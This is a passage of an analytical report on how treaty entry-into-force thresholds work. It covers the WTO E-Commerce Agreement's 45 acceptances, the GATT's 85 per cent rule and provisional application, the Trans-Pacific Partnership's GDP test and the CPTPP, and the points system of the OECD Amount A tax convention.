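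The agreement enters into force on the thirtieth day after the 45th acceptance. It is unclear how many governments have accepted so far, but most of the work seems to remain. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) reported in June that participants were aiming for mid-2027. According to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, Switzerland began a public consultation on the agreement only on 14 October, and it runs until 28 January 2027.

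### What the number 45 requires

The European Union's single acceptance counts as 27, one for each of its member states. The other 39 participants count as one each.

| Participants that accept | Acceptances counted | Does the agreement start? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the EU | 39 | No |
| The EU and 17 others | 44 | No |
| The EU and 18 others | 45 | Yes |
| Everyone except China, Japan and the United Kingdom | 63 | Yes |

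Among the present participants, therefore, only the EU has a veto. The agreement could start with the EU and 18 small economies, even if China, Japan and the United Kingdom stayed out. Any WTO member may accept, so outsiders could weaken the EU's position by joining. But eTrade for all (2026) reports that 73 members support the text, so the agreement could start without the EU only if nearly every supporter outside the EU accepted.

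The figure of 70 per cent of world trade is not used in this calculation. The participants' joint press release, the WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026), gives it to show the size of the group. It covers all trade, not just electronic commerce. If the agreement had required 80 or 90 per cent of world trade, the 66 members could not have brought it into force even if all had ratified.

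In the press release, the negotiators said they wanted to begin because research by WTO and OECD economists suggests that the world forgoes about $159 billion of trade a year while the agreement is not in use. Neither the press release nor the declaration explains the choice of 45. It is the smallest whole number that is at least two thirds of 67. Two thirds of participants must accept an amendment to the agreement, so the drafters may have had that fraction in mind.

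### Why a count can be enough for rules

The agreement's content suggests why its drafters could omit a trade-share threshold. In an MFN tariff cut, such a threshold limits how much participants give away to free riders.

Most electronic commerce rules do not involve this kind of sacrifice. If Peru recognises electronic signatures and puts its customs forms online, Peruvian companies save time and money whether or not India does the same. Foreign companies benefit too, but this does Peru little harm. Peru would gain more if India joined, because documents could then pass electronically in both directions, but it still benefits from its own reform if India stays out.

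Unlike an MFN tariff cut, the agreement also lets participants keep some benefits for themselves. It expressly creates no rights for WTO members that have not accepted it. The ban on duties applies to transmissions between participants. A participant that has made the relevant services commitments must also open public payment systems to financial companies from other participants.

That protection may have gaps. Adlung and Mamdouh noted in 2016 that where a separate agreement overlaps with the WTO's rules on services, the MFN obligation in those rules still applies. Payment services are a likely example. If an Indian bank were refused access that a Singaporean bank receives, it might have a case under the existing rules. Participants would then have some free riders, though only in a small part of the agreement.

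Agreements on rules do not always set their threshold by simply counting participants. The WTO members that agreed on common rules for licensing services accounted for 92 per cent of world services trade, and negotiators had also wanted broad coverage for telecommunications rules. In both cases participants wrote the rules into their WTO schedules and extended the benefits to all members. Adlung and Mamdouh thought governments could do the same for electronic commerce by copying rules like those in the Trans-Pacific Partnership into their services schedules, which would have avoided the need for consensus. However, a substantial part of the E-Commerce Agreement deals with customs forms and other paperwork for goods, and services schedules are poorly suited to such rules.

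A low entry requirement also carries less risk when participants can leave easily. Any party can withdraw from the E-Commerce Agreement on 60 days' notice, whereas a government that wants to restore a bound tariff normally has to negotiate compensation. If only small economies accepted the agreement alongside the EU at first, a disappointed participant could withdraw. However, a minimum number of acceptances cannot guarantee a useful agreement. Common digital rules are much more useful if China and Japan take part, and the agreement could reach 45 acceptances without either.

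### The dispute over consensus

India and Pakistan put the interim arrangements on the agenda of the WTO's General Council in July 2026. The United States and Brazil, which normally favour plurilateral work, supported India and Pakistan, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States insisted that the agreement was not a WTO agreement, and Brazil also questioned its status.

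Pakistan objected that the participants were using the WTO's Director-General to receive their acceptances, and its Secretariat to support the agreement, without other members' approval. It did not object to the agreement's content. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements and their new committee would operate without consensus, and warned that they could set a precedent with fundamental consequences for the organisation.

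Part of the participants' answer is in the text, where they affirm their existing WTO obligations, impose nothing on outsiders, allow any WTO member to join, and say they still intend to seek consensus for Annex 4. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had sent certified copies of the agreement in June. She told the council that her role complied with international law and that WTO rules did not prevent it, but urged the participants to settle their position with the other members. Singapore and China defended the arrangements.

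The participants have the better argument about their right to make an agreement. Governments may conclude treaties among themselves, and the consensus rule protects a WTO member from new obligations that it has not accepted, but this agreement imposes none on India. The Warwick Commission's distinction between kinds of veto also favours the participants, particularly against Pakistan, because a government that accepts the substance of an agreement cannot easily claim that it harms a vital interest. However, the agreement does not fully meet the commission's conditions because it withholds its rights from non-participants.

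The objection to using WTO staff and officials is stronger. A critique published by Third World Network points out that the participants could have asked one or more governments to receive the acceptances. They chose the Director-General instead, which makes the agreement look closer to the WTO than it legally is. If other groups do the same, admission to Annex 4 and the power to refuse it will both matter less. India would then lose bargaining power, which may explain why it resists even an agreement that imposes no obligations on it.

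Opposition to plurilaterals is less uniform than statements by groups of countries suggest. In October, Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observed that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about plurilaterals, although two thirds of its members had joined one on investment. India has also blocked that agreement from being added to Annex 4. On 24 September 2026, the e-commerce participants circulated written replies to India's questions. They can bring their agreement into force without India's consent, but they need that consent to make it part of WTO law.

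## Two trade treaties that never met their thresholds: the GATT of 1947 and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed trade among its members for almost fifty years without ever formally entering into force. Its text required acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the negotiating countries' trade, and hardly any government accepted. Governments instead applied it provisionally. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve Pacific countries signed in 2016, similarly required ratification by countries with 85 per cent of the group's gross domestic product. That became impossible when the United States, with about 60 per cent, decided not to ratify, and the other signatories wrote a new treaty with a different entry rule.

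### The 85 per cent rule in Article XXVI

Under an early draft, the GATT would have entered into force once a set number of governments had accepted it. In July 1947 a working party of five delegations, including the American and British ones, recommended that the threshold instead be acceptance by governments accounting for 85 per cent of trade. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Tariff Negotiations Working Party* explains that this figure would require most of the important trading countries to accept, while allowing for a few that did not.

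The final text of October 1947, reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, put this rule in Article XXVI. It measured coverage against the external trade of the governments that had signed the conference's Final Act, so the trade of countries outside the talks did not count. Annex H gave each government's share as a fixed percentage. The drafters calculated the shares by averaging trade in 1938, the last normal year before the war, with trade in the latest twelve months on record. They had to estimate recent figures for China, South Africa and most colonies, but thought the possible error small. Because the treaty itself listed the percentages, nobody could later dispute them the way the United States and Europe disputed telecommunications coverage in 1996.

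GATT members revised the list in 1955, using average trade from 1949 to 1953. The table gives the largest shares on both lists. The first list is as reproduced in Papers Past, and the second is from *Article XXVI*, a chapter of the WTO's legal guide to the GATT.

| Government | 1947 list (per cent) | 1955 list, including Japan (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.7 | 19.8 |
| United States | 25.2 | 20.1 |
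| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| France | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| West Germany | not listed | 5.2 |

Any country with more than 15 per cent of the trade could block this threshold, and Britain and the United States each had more than that on both lists. Britain's share was so large partly because the figures included its colonies' trade.

### How the agreement started without meeting the condition

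In June 1947, United Nations officials sent delegations a questionnaire, and most replied that their parliaments would have to approve the GATT, which could take months (Santana 2017, *70th Anniversary of the GATT*). The working party expected a delay of about six months after signature and did not want to hold back the tariff cuts for that long.

The governments negotiating the GATT also expected it to be temporary. They were drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization, which would absorb the agreement, and they copied most of the GATT's rules on matters such as import quotas and subsidies from that draft. The Dutch delegation wondered why a parliament should have to approve nearly the same provisions twice.

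The solution was a separate Protocol of Provisional Application, which would take effect only if eight governments signed it by 15 November 1947: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States. Six signed on 30 October, and Australia and France followed before the deadline. The eight had 81.6 per cent of the trade listed in Annex H, so even their full acceptance of the GATT would not have met its 85 per cent threshold.

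The protocol took effect on 1 January 1948. By the end of June every other government on the list had signed it except Chile, which had 0.6 per cent of the listed trade and joined later under its own protocol. Governments with more than 99 per cent of that trade had therefore agreed to apply a treaty that needed 85 per cent to enter into force.

The GATT's signatories agreed to apply only some of it in full. According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, these were the parts containing most-favoured-nation treatment, the tariff schedules and the procedural articles. Signatories had to apply Part II, which held most of the other trade rules, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Trade lawyers call this a grandfather clause because it protects older laws from newer rules. A government could also stop applying the agreement on sixty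 days' notice, as China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia did between 1950 and 1953.

### Why hardly any government accepted

Only Liberia, in 1950, and Haiti, in 1952, accepted the GATT definitively, and Liberia left in 1953. Neither country was on the 1947 list of trade shares, so at first their acceptances added nothing to coverage. Haiti's share on the 1955 list was 0.1 per cent, and coverage by definitive acceptances never rose above that.

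While the International Trade Organization still seemed likely, governments had little reason to ask their parliaments to approve the GATT, its temporary substitute. That reason for waiting disappeared in 1950, when it became clear that the US Congress would not approve the organisation's charter. But by then the GATT was working and exporters already had the tariff cuts their governments had negotiated, so definitive acceptance would have brought them very little more.

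It was also awkward for the United States. Time's *The Fight Over GATT* notes that the agreement never went to Congress, because President Truman had approved it under his existing powers to negotiate tariffs. He could not use those powers to change older American laws that conflicted with Part II. Congress remained wary, and *Trade Agreements Extension Act of 1955* (1955), a committee report, proposed an amendment so that passing that year's trade bill would imply neither approval nor disapproval of the organisational provisions in such agreements.

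American reluctance also weakened other governments' reasons for accepting the agreement. Together they had 79.9 per cent on the 1955 list, too little to bring the agreement into force without the United States.

In March 1955 GATT members tried to remove the legal obstacle by agreeing unanimously that a government could accept the agreement definitively and still keep the exemption for its old laws. The government would have to list the main laws concerned, and each year the members would review its progress in changing them. GATT (1965), a note by the head of the agreement's secretariat, reports that no government had taken up the offer by September 1958. The note calls the continuing provisional status "anomalous" and urges members to end it, but this attempt also failed.

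Conflicting laws cannot fully explain this failure, since the 1955 offer would have let governments keep them. But it would also have exposed those laws to annual discussion. Britain, Canada, Denmark, South Africa, the United States and West Germany reported such laws when GATT members asked in the 1950s, and together they had about 55 per cent of the trade on the 1955 list. For them, definitive acceptance meant more scrutiny in return for market access they already had.

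The European Economic Community proposed definitive application again in 1977. A diplomatic report signed Bottomley records support from Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Hungary. The American representative agreed that it would have a good psychological effect but had reservations because of existing American laws. The Swiss representative doubted that it was necessary, because new codes under negotiation would do much the same. By this time the list of trade shares was badly out of date, because its percentages had been fixed to prevent disputes over the figures. It still gave Japan 2.3 per cent, based on its trade in the years just after the war, and left out the many countries that had joined since 1955.

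The members set the same threshold for the Organization for Trade Cooperation, a body they designed in 1955 to administer the GATT. The United Nations' *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* records that the organisation's founding agreement needed acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the members' total external trade. The United States again held a blocking share, Congress did not approve the agreement, and the organisation never came into existence.

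### What provisional application cost

The GATT's provisional status weakened the rules in Part II, which bound governments unequally depending on the laws they had in 1947 or, for later members, when they joined. It did not weaken the tariff cuts, and by 1955 the agreement covered 58,000 tariff concessions, according to Time.

GATT members limited the damage by interpreting the grandfather clause narrowly. In 1949 they decided that it protected only laws that left the executive no choice. Brazil could keep some higher taxes on foreign goods because only its legislature could change the rates. Norway failed with the same defence of its restrictions on apple and pear imports in 1989, because the 1934 law it relied on allowed the king to ban imports but did not require him to.

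A GATT panel added another limit in 1984, in a dispute over an American copyright rule that protected domestic printers. Congress had decided in 1976 that the rule would expire in 1982, then extended it. The panel found that a government could keep an old law or bring it closer to the GATT, but could not then reverse the change, even if the law ended up no further from the GATT than it had been in 1947.

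These limits still left important exemptions. The United States could impose extra duties on subsidised imports without showing that they had injured an American industry, although the GATT required such proof. After a new code on subsidies was agreed in 1979, the United States applied the injury test to countries that had signed the code but not to others, most of them developing countries. In 1990 the European Community described such privileges as "fundamentally inequitable" towards countries that had changed their laws or never claimed an exemption. Raghavan (1990) reports that the Community proposed phasing out the privileges, but that it could not explain why it did not seek to bring the GATT into force instead.

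The WTO ended provisional application by replacing the original GATT. Governments that joined the WTO from January 1995 accepted a new version of the agreement in full, and the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) expressly excludes the provisional terms on which later members had joined the original. The original GATT ended on 1 January 1996 without having met its threshold.

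### Article 30.5 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership covered tariffs, services, investment, intellectual property and much else. Its signatories were Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, the United States and Vietnam. As a free-trade agreement, it was exempt from the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, so its participants could limit the tariff cuts to one another. They therefore did not need a high threshold to limit free riding, but the threshold did assure the smaller countries that they would not have to carry out the agreement before the large markets opened.

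DFAT's *Final Provisions*, the treaty's last chapter as published by Australia's foreign ministry, contains the entry rule. Article 30.5 offered two routes:

- The agreement would enter into force 60 days after all twelve signatories had completed their domestic procedures.
- If some had not done so within two years of signature, it could start with at least six signatories that together had at least 85 per cent of the twelve countries' combined GDP in 2013.

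If six such signatories were ready when the two years ended, the agreement would start 60 days later. If not, it would start 60 days after the condition was met, however long that took. The twelve countries signed on 4 February 2016, so the agreement could not have started by the second route before April 2018.

A footnote specified GDP in current US dollars, as reported by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). By the IMF's figures for 2013, American GDP was about $16.8 trillion, Japanese GDP about $4.9 trillion and the total for all twelve countries about $27.8 trillion. Dividing each country's GDP by the total gives the following shares.

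| Signatory | Share of 2013 GDP (per cent) | Coverage if it alone stays out (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60.4 | 39.6 |
| Japan | 17.7 | 82.3 |
| Canada | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| Australia | 5.4 | 94.6 |
| Mexico | 4.5 | 95.5 |

The United States and Japan each had a blocking share. Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reports that Japan proposed the rule. The yen fell steeply against the dollar after 2013, and on 2015 GDP Japan's share would have been about 15 or 16 per cent, depending on the edition of the IMF's figures. The footnote did not name an edition. This made no difference with 2013 as the base year, but with 2015 it could have decided whether Japan had a veto.

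The minimum of six signatories protected the smaller countries in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia had about 90 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP, so without that minimum those four could have brought the agreement into force by themselves. The seven smallest signatories had only about 5 per cent, but if all of them had stayed out, only five countries would have remained, too few for the agreement to enter into force.

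Article 30.5 also gave signatories a reason not to wait, because any that had not ratified when the agreement took effect could join later only if the existing parties approved.

### The American withdrawal of January 2017

Japan completed its ratification of the Trans-Pacific Partnership on 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president. Three days later Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, and on 30 January his administration notified the other signatories that it did not intend to become a party. The United States had signed the agreement but never ratified it, so it had no obligations under it.

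The promise was enough to stop the agreement because Article 30.5 measured coverage against the combined GDP of all the original signatories, still including the United States. The United States accounted for 60 per cent of that total, so the other eleven would have reached only 39.6 per cent even if all had ratified, less than half of what they needed. The rule has no final deadline, so a later American ratification could in theory still revive the treaty.

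### The eleven write a new entry rule

The remaining countries could have kept the 85 per cent test and recalculated the total without the United States. Japan would then have had about 45 per cent of their combined GDP and Canada about 17 per cent, so Canada would have gained a veto. That would have been a risk, since in November 2017 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, failed to attend a meeting at which the eleven leaders had planned to endorse the revised deal.

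The eleven remaining countries instead dropped the GDP requirement. On 8 March 2018 they signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a short treaty that incorporates most of the original text but replaces its rule for entry into force. The new treaty would take effect 60 days after six signatories or half of them, whichever was fewer, had completed their legal procedures. With eleven signatories, both thresholds required six governments, but five would have been enough if one country had refused to sign.

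Under this rule no single country could stop the agreement, and the six smallest signatories, with about a tenth of the group's GDP, could have brought it into force without any large economy. Mexico, Japan, Singapore, New Zealand, Canada and Australia ratified first. They had about 91 per cent of the eleven countries' GDP, enough to pass the old percentage test on the recalculated total. Australia's notification on 31 October 2018 completed the six, and the agreement entered into force on 30 December. The other five could join by notifying their ratification, without anyone's approval, and the last of them, Brunei, did so in 2023.

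### Provisional application compared with a new treaty

Provisional application suited the GATT because the American government wanted to take part and had the power to cut tariffs, but could not easily get the whole agreement through Congress. It kept the United States, the world's largest economy, in the agreement. It would not have helped the Trans-Pacific Partnership, because the Trump administration did not want to apply that agreement on any terms.

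The eleven remaining TPP countries could go ahead without the United States because their tariff cuts applied only to one another. American exporters lost the preferences they would have received, while Japanese importers could import Australian and Canadian beef at lower duties.

The eleven lost the preferential access to the American market that had persuaded several of them to accept rules they disliked. They suspended 22 of those rules, many of them American demands on intellectual property, but kept most of the rest. Vietnam, which had hoped above all to sell more clothing and shoes in the United States, still took on most of its commitments.

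The drawbacks of applying the GATT provisionally took longer to appear. Its members gave up little in 1948, when everyone expected the arrangement to be brief, but the exemptions outlasted the circumstances that had justified them. Provisional members already had the market access they wanted, so they had no incentive to accept the full agreement, and other governments could not exclude them without losing access to their markets. The eleven Pacific countries had binding rules in force less than two years after the American withdrawal, whereas the GATT's members waited until 1995.

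## The Amount A tax convention: how its threshold works

The convention on Amount A cannot enter into force without the United States. At least 30 states must ratify it, and together they must hold at least 600 of the 999 points. Each point represents about a thousandth of the parent companies that the tax would cover. The United States has 486 points, so all the other states together have only 513.

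More than 140 countries and territories negotiated the convention in the Inclusive Framework, a group that the OECD runs with the G20. The OECD published the text as *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* in October 2023 but has not opened it for signature. The final version was due in June 2024 and had still not appeared that December, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pillar One of Global Tax Reform Faces a Tipping Point in 2025* (2024), so the rules are still in draft.

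### What Amount A would do

Tax treaties normally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Amount A would let a country tax part of the profits of the largest multinational groups because they have customers there. A group is in scope if its yearly revenue exceeds €20 billion and its profit before tax exceeds 10 per cent of revenue. An OECD overview of the convention, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), lists exclusions for oil and mining, regulated financial services, defence and certain mainly domestic businesses. If a group fails the tests but one of the divisions in its published accounts passes them, that division is in scope.

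The profit that customers' countries may tax is a quarter of what the group earns above a 10 per cent margin:

Amount A profit = 25 per cent × (profit − 10 per cent of revenue)

Suppose a group has revenue of €50 billion and profit of €15 billion. Its profit exceeds 10 per cent of its revenue by €10 billion, and a quarter of that excess, €2.5 billion, is Amount A profit. The countries where the group sells divide this in proportion to sales, so a country with 4 per cent of the sales could tax €100 million of profit. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, it would collect €25 million. A country qualifies if the group's sales there reach €1 million a year, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion. A country's allocation shrinks if it already taxes some of the group's excess profit under existing rules.

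For 2021, the OECD (2023) estimated that 106 groups would have been in scope and that countries would have gained the right to tax about $205 billion of their profits. Digital businesses, broadly defined to include electronics manufacturers, accounted for about 53 per cent of that sum, according to OECD (2023) briefing slides. Worldwide tax revenue would have risen by between $17 billion and $32 billion, because the right to tax would have moved from low-tax to higher-tax countries. Low-, middle- and high-income countries would all have gained on average, and the poorest would have gained most relative to their existing corporate tax revenue. Investment hubs, which the OECD defines as places where the stock of inward foreign direct investment exceeds 150 per cent of GDP, would have lost revenue.

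In return, participants would abolish their digital services taxes for all companies, including those too small for Amount A. The convention lists existing taxes in eight countries: Austria, France, India, Italy, Spain, Tunisia, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

### Who gives relief from double taxation

Some country already has the right to tax the profit that Amount A reallocates. To stop groups from paying tax on it twice, the convention requires certain countries to give relief, and those countries bear the cost of the reform.

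Which countries give relief depends on where a group's profits are unusually high for its activity there. For each country, the group divides its profit by its depreciation and payroll costs. A subsidiary that holds patents and employs few people may have a ratio many times that of a factory. The countries with the highest ratios give relief first, and those with lower ratios contribute only if some of the profit still needs relief. Countries where the group earns little profit are mostly exempt.

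Slides for an OECD webinar, *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), give an example in which a group has €500 million of Amount A profit, all taxable in country A. Country B has €100 million of excess profit in a high tier and €400 million in the tier below, while country C has €300 million and €600 million. B and C give relief for the whole €400 million in the high tier. They divide the remaining €100 million of Amount A profit in proportion to their lower-tier profits, so B relieves another €40 million and C another €60 million, bringing their totals to €140 million and €360 million.

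The residence of the group's parent company plays no part in this calculation. The parent's home country often has to give relief, because many groups keep large profits at home, but the OECD estimated that around 70 per cent of the reallocated taxing rights would come from investment hubs. Singapore and Luxembourg, two of the best-known hubs, have no points. Counting parent companies is therefore only a rough test of whether the countries that must give relief have joined.

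The home country still matters for other reasons. Its tax authority would normally receive the group's single Amount A return and pass it to the other countries, and the parent would normally make the payments. The convention would also leave tax treaties with non-participants unchanged. If the United States stayed out, its treaties would still limit how other countries could tax American companies, which make up nearly half of those in scope.

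### The points in Annex I

Annex I of the convention gives points to 18 jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Points | Jurisdiction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 486 | India | 15 |
| China | 94 | Netherlands | 15 |
| Hong Kong | 88 | Spain | 15 |
| France | 56 | South Korea | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | Belgium | 9 |
| Japan | 47 | Canada | 6 |
| Germany | 45 | Denmark | 4 |
| Switzerland | 34 | Mexico | 2 |
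| Ireland | 21 | Saudi Arabia | 2 |

Jurisdictions not on the list have no points. The seven EU members on the list have 165 points between them, but the EU itself has no vote because only states can sign.

Article 47 describes the points as each jurisdiction's share, out of a thousand, of the ultimate parent entities of the groups in scope. The annex does not explain how the drafters counted. The OECD estimates that 74 to 106 groups would have been in scope each year from 2017 to 2021, so one group would have been worth between 9 and 14 points. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are therefore too small to come from a single year's list.

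The scores fit a count over several years. The smallest total that produces all eighteen scores after rounding is 467, with 227 for the United States, 44 for China, 41 for Hong Kong and one each for Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Over five years, that averages 93 groups a year, well within the OECD's range. If the drafters counted this way, Mexico's 2 points represent one group in scope in one year out of five. Rounding would also explain why the points add up to 999.

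Each group adds the same number of points to its home country's score, regardless of its size or profit. Suppose one group earns €90 billion on revenue of €300 billion, and another earns €2.2 billion on revenue of €21 billion. They have equal weight, even though the first has €15 billion of Amount A profit, 600 times the second's €25 million.

Like the GATT's list of trade shares, the annex sets the figures before governments ratify. These figures cannot change before the convention enters into force, because the Conference of the Parties, which has the power to update them, will not exist until then.

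### Thirty ratifications and 600 points

Article 48 requires at least 30 states to ratify, accept or approve the convention, and those states must together hold at least 600 points. Some combinations of states come very close to 600 points, but each would also need enough other ratifications to reach 30.

| States with points that ratify | Points | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States, with Hong Kong | 513 | No |
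| The United States and China | 580 | No |
| The United States, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium | 600 | Yes |
| The United States, China and Ireland | 601 | Yes |
| Everyone except China and Hong Kong | 817 | Yes |

The United States is the only country with a blocking share, which at this threshold is anything above about 40 per cent. If it ratified, the agreement would need only 114 more points. Other jurisdictions could then stop it only by withholding at least 400 of their 513 points. China, Hong Kong, the seven EU members and the United Kingdom have 396 points together, which is too few. The United States, Japan, Switzerland and the other five point-holders have the remaining 603 and could go ahead without them.

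The separate requirement of thirty ratifications prevents the groups' home countries from bringing the convention into force by themselves. Only 17 states have points; Hong Kong also has points, but it is not a state and cannot ratify. Even if all 17 ratified, another 13 ratifications would have to come from states without points, most of which are countries where the groups have customers but no headquarters. This requirement gives no single country a veto, because well over a hundred countries could supply the ratifications.

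### The meeting that sets the date

Once these two conditions are met, the Secretary-General of the OECD, who is the convention's depositary, must call a meeting within three months. There, the states that have ratified decide whether to bring the convention into force and on what date. The decision needs a simple majority of those states, and its supporters must again represent 600 points.

The United States would therefore have a second veto. It could ratify, allow the count to pass 600 and then vote against every proposed date. This might be useful if other countries still had digital services taxes that it wanted repealed first.

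States without points could also block the start if enough of them had ratified. For example, if all 17 states with points and 30 others ratified, a majority would be 24 of the 47, so the 17 would need support from at least seven of the others. If the meeting reached no decision, the states would normally meet again every six months, with no final deadline.

Article 48 also lists what the states must take into account. One factor is how many of the countries that would have to give relief have joined. This partly makes up for parent companies being a weak proxy, since the states could wait for an important investment hub that has no points. Another is the goal that participants be geographically diverse and account for about 60 per cent or more of world GDP. The United States, China and Ireland would meet the points condition with less than half of world GDP, so this goal could well affect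 the debate. But unlike the GDP test in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, it is not binding, so a majority with 600 points could bring the convention into force with a smaller share.

In the telecommunications and financial services protocols, a similar decision could bring an agreement into force even if it had missed its entry condition. In the Amount A convention, the states vote only after they have met the condition, so the vote can delay entry into force but cannot waive the condition.

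### Hong Kong's 88 points

Hong Kong has nearly as many points as mainland China, but they count only if China declares that the convention applies to Hong Kong. Article 42 lets a state make such a declaration for a territory whose international relations it is responsible for, and the territory's points are then added to the state's own. China could make the declaration when signing, when ratifying or at any later time.

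If China ratified and made the declaration, it would add 182 points, and the United States and China would together have 668. If China ratified without the declaration, they would have 580, 20 short of the 600 required. China could therefore ratify early and decide later whether to supply the missing points, although France or Japan could supply them instead.

If China never made the declaration, Hong Kong's points would remain in the total of 999 but could not count toward the threshold. The largest possible count would be 911 with the United States and 425 without it. Blocking the agreement would also be easier for other objectors. If the United States joined, they would need to withhold 312 points, compared with 400 if Hong Kong's points were available.

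### Reasons for 600 points

The OECD's *Cover Note by the Inclusive Framework to the Progress Report* (2022) is the nearest thing to an official explanation of the threshold. In it, the Inclusive Framework said that the convention would need ratification by a "critical mass" of countries, including both the home countries of "a substantial majority of the in-scope companies" and the other key jurisdictions that would have to give relief.

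Only the first requirement became a fixed number. The second is a matter for the states to consider at their meeting. The note does not give a percentage, and Article 48 does not explain the choice of 600. Sixty per cent is a reasonable reading of "substantial majority", but so are 55 and 67. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) repeated the figures of 30 jurisdictions and 60 per cent of parent companies without explaining them. It made a temporary freeze on new digital services taxes conditional on signatures meeting those figures.

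The main criticism of the threshold is that it makes the convention's entry into force depend on the US Congress. The EU Tax Observatory's *The Long Road to Pillar One Implementation* (2023) calculated that the convention could not enter into force without US ratification, and noted that Congress had so far opposed the reform. It estimated that a convention without the United States would still cover 37 multinational groups and make €38 billion of profit available for redistribution. Article 48 prevents the other countries from bringing even this smaller agreement into force.

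With a threshold of 500 points, the other jurisdictions could in theory have started without the United States, but with only 13 points to spare. Any one of ten states could then have blocked them, including India, Spain and the Netherlands with 15 points each. China would have had to bring in Hong Kong as well. The threshold would have had to be far lower for a realistic group to go ahead without the United States.

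It is also doubtful that the other countries would have wanted to proceed without the United States. France and the United Kingdom would have had to give up digital services taxes on American companies, while their treaties with the United States continued to protect many of those companies' profits from Amount A. The American veto therefore results from the convention's purpose as well as from the 600-point threshold. If the main purpose is to replace taxes on American digital companies with a share of their profits, an agreement that leaves those companies out has little value.

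### Counting firms or profits

The cover note refers to in-scope companies, and Article 47 requires a count of parent companies. Neither explains why profits do not count toward the threshold. A practical advantage is that parent companies are easier to count than profits are to measure. A group's Amount A profit depends on detailed accounting adjustments and may change a lot from year to year, so using profits would have given governments more to argue about when they drew up Annex I.

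The American share depends on whether groups or profits are counted. The EU Tax Observatory put American companies at 46 per cent of the groups covered but 58 per cent of the profits to be redistributed, which implies that the average American group has about 1.6 times as much redistributed profit as the average group from elsewhere. The American share of groups is a little lower here than in Annex I, probably because the two calculations used different data.

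| Measure | United States (per cent) | All others (per cent) | What the United States needs from others to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in Annex I | 48.6 | 51.4 | 11.4 |
| Groups, EU Tax Observatory | 46 | 54 | 14 |
| Redistributed profits, EU Tax Observatory | 58 | 42 | 2 |

The United States has a veto whichever measure is used. If the convention counted profits, the United States could reach 60 per cent with one medium-sized partner, so other countries' participation would matter less. Because the convention counts firms instead, China is the only country that could be enough as a single partner, and only if it brought in Hong Kong. Otherwise the United States needs at least two partners, or three if China is not among them. Counting firms therefore slightly favours France, Japan and the other home countries.

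A third possibility was to weight countries by the relief they would have to give. This would have measured directly whether the countries bearing the cost had joined. But investment hubs would lose revenue, and if they had about 70 per cent of the weight, they could together have blocked a 60 per cent threshold. Counting parent companies avoids giving them that power, but the convention could then meet its threshold while several important hubs remained outside, with no duty to give relief. A group with large profits in such a hub might then pay tax on the same profits twice. The states would have to weigh that risk at their meeting without a numerical test.

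### What would happen if a country withdrew

Unlike the Information Technology Agreement, the Amount A convention has a coverage test that continues to apply after the convention enters into force. Under Article 51, the convention terminates if a party's withdrawal leaves the remaining parties with fewer than 550 points.

An American withdrawal would therefore end the convention. Even if every other jurisdiction with points had joined, they would have only 513, 37 short of the limit. If participation were complete, no other party could end the convention alone, because none holds more than the 449 points it could lose without falling below the limit.

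With fewer parties, other countries could also end the convention by leaving. Suppose it started with exactly 600 points, from the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium. If the United Kingdom left, 551 points would remain and the convention would continue. If France left, only 544 would remain and it would end. Each additional country with points makes the convention less dependent on each of the smaller home countries, but no less dependent on the United States.

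No party could give notice of withdrawal during the convention's first five years, a rule to which India has objected. After that, a withdrawal would take effect at the start of the first calendar year that begins at least twelve months after the notice. If the convention entered into force in March 2030, for example, the United States could give notice in March 2035 and leave on 1 January 2037, and the convention would end for all parties that day.

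The test applies only when a party withdraws. If the parties' share of parent companies fell below 550 points because new groups emerged elsewhere, the convention would continue. It therefore has no remedy for the kind of gradual loss of coverage that worried China in the information technology talks. It is unclear what would happen if a party left after the total had fallen to 540, since the withdrawal would not have caused the fall below 550.

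### Updating the points

The Conference of the Parties must update the points for the first time when it reviews how well the convention is working, seven to eight years after entry into force. It must update them again at least a year after a successful review, and every five years after that. The updated points would determine whether a withdrawal ends the convention.

The United States could eventually lose its power to end the convention. If it had 450 points or fewer out of 1,000, the other countries would have at least 550 and could continue without it, provided that every home country had joined. On the EU Tax Observatory's figure of 46 per cent for the American share, the others would have 540 points, 10 too few.

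The convention requires the points to be updated, but the Conference normally decides by consensus, and Article 47 provides no other method for updating them. A party that stood to lose influence could refuse to agree to new figures. The convention does not specify what would happen then, but the old figures would presumably remain in use.

### Objections under Article 43

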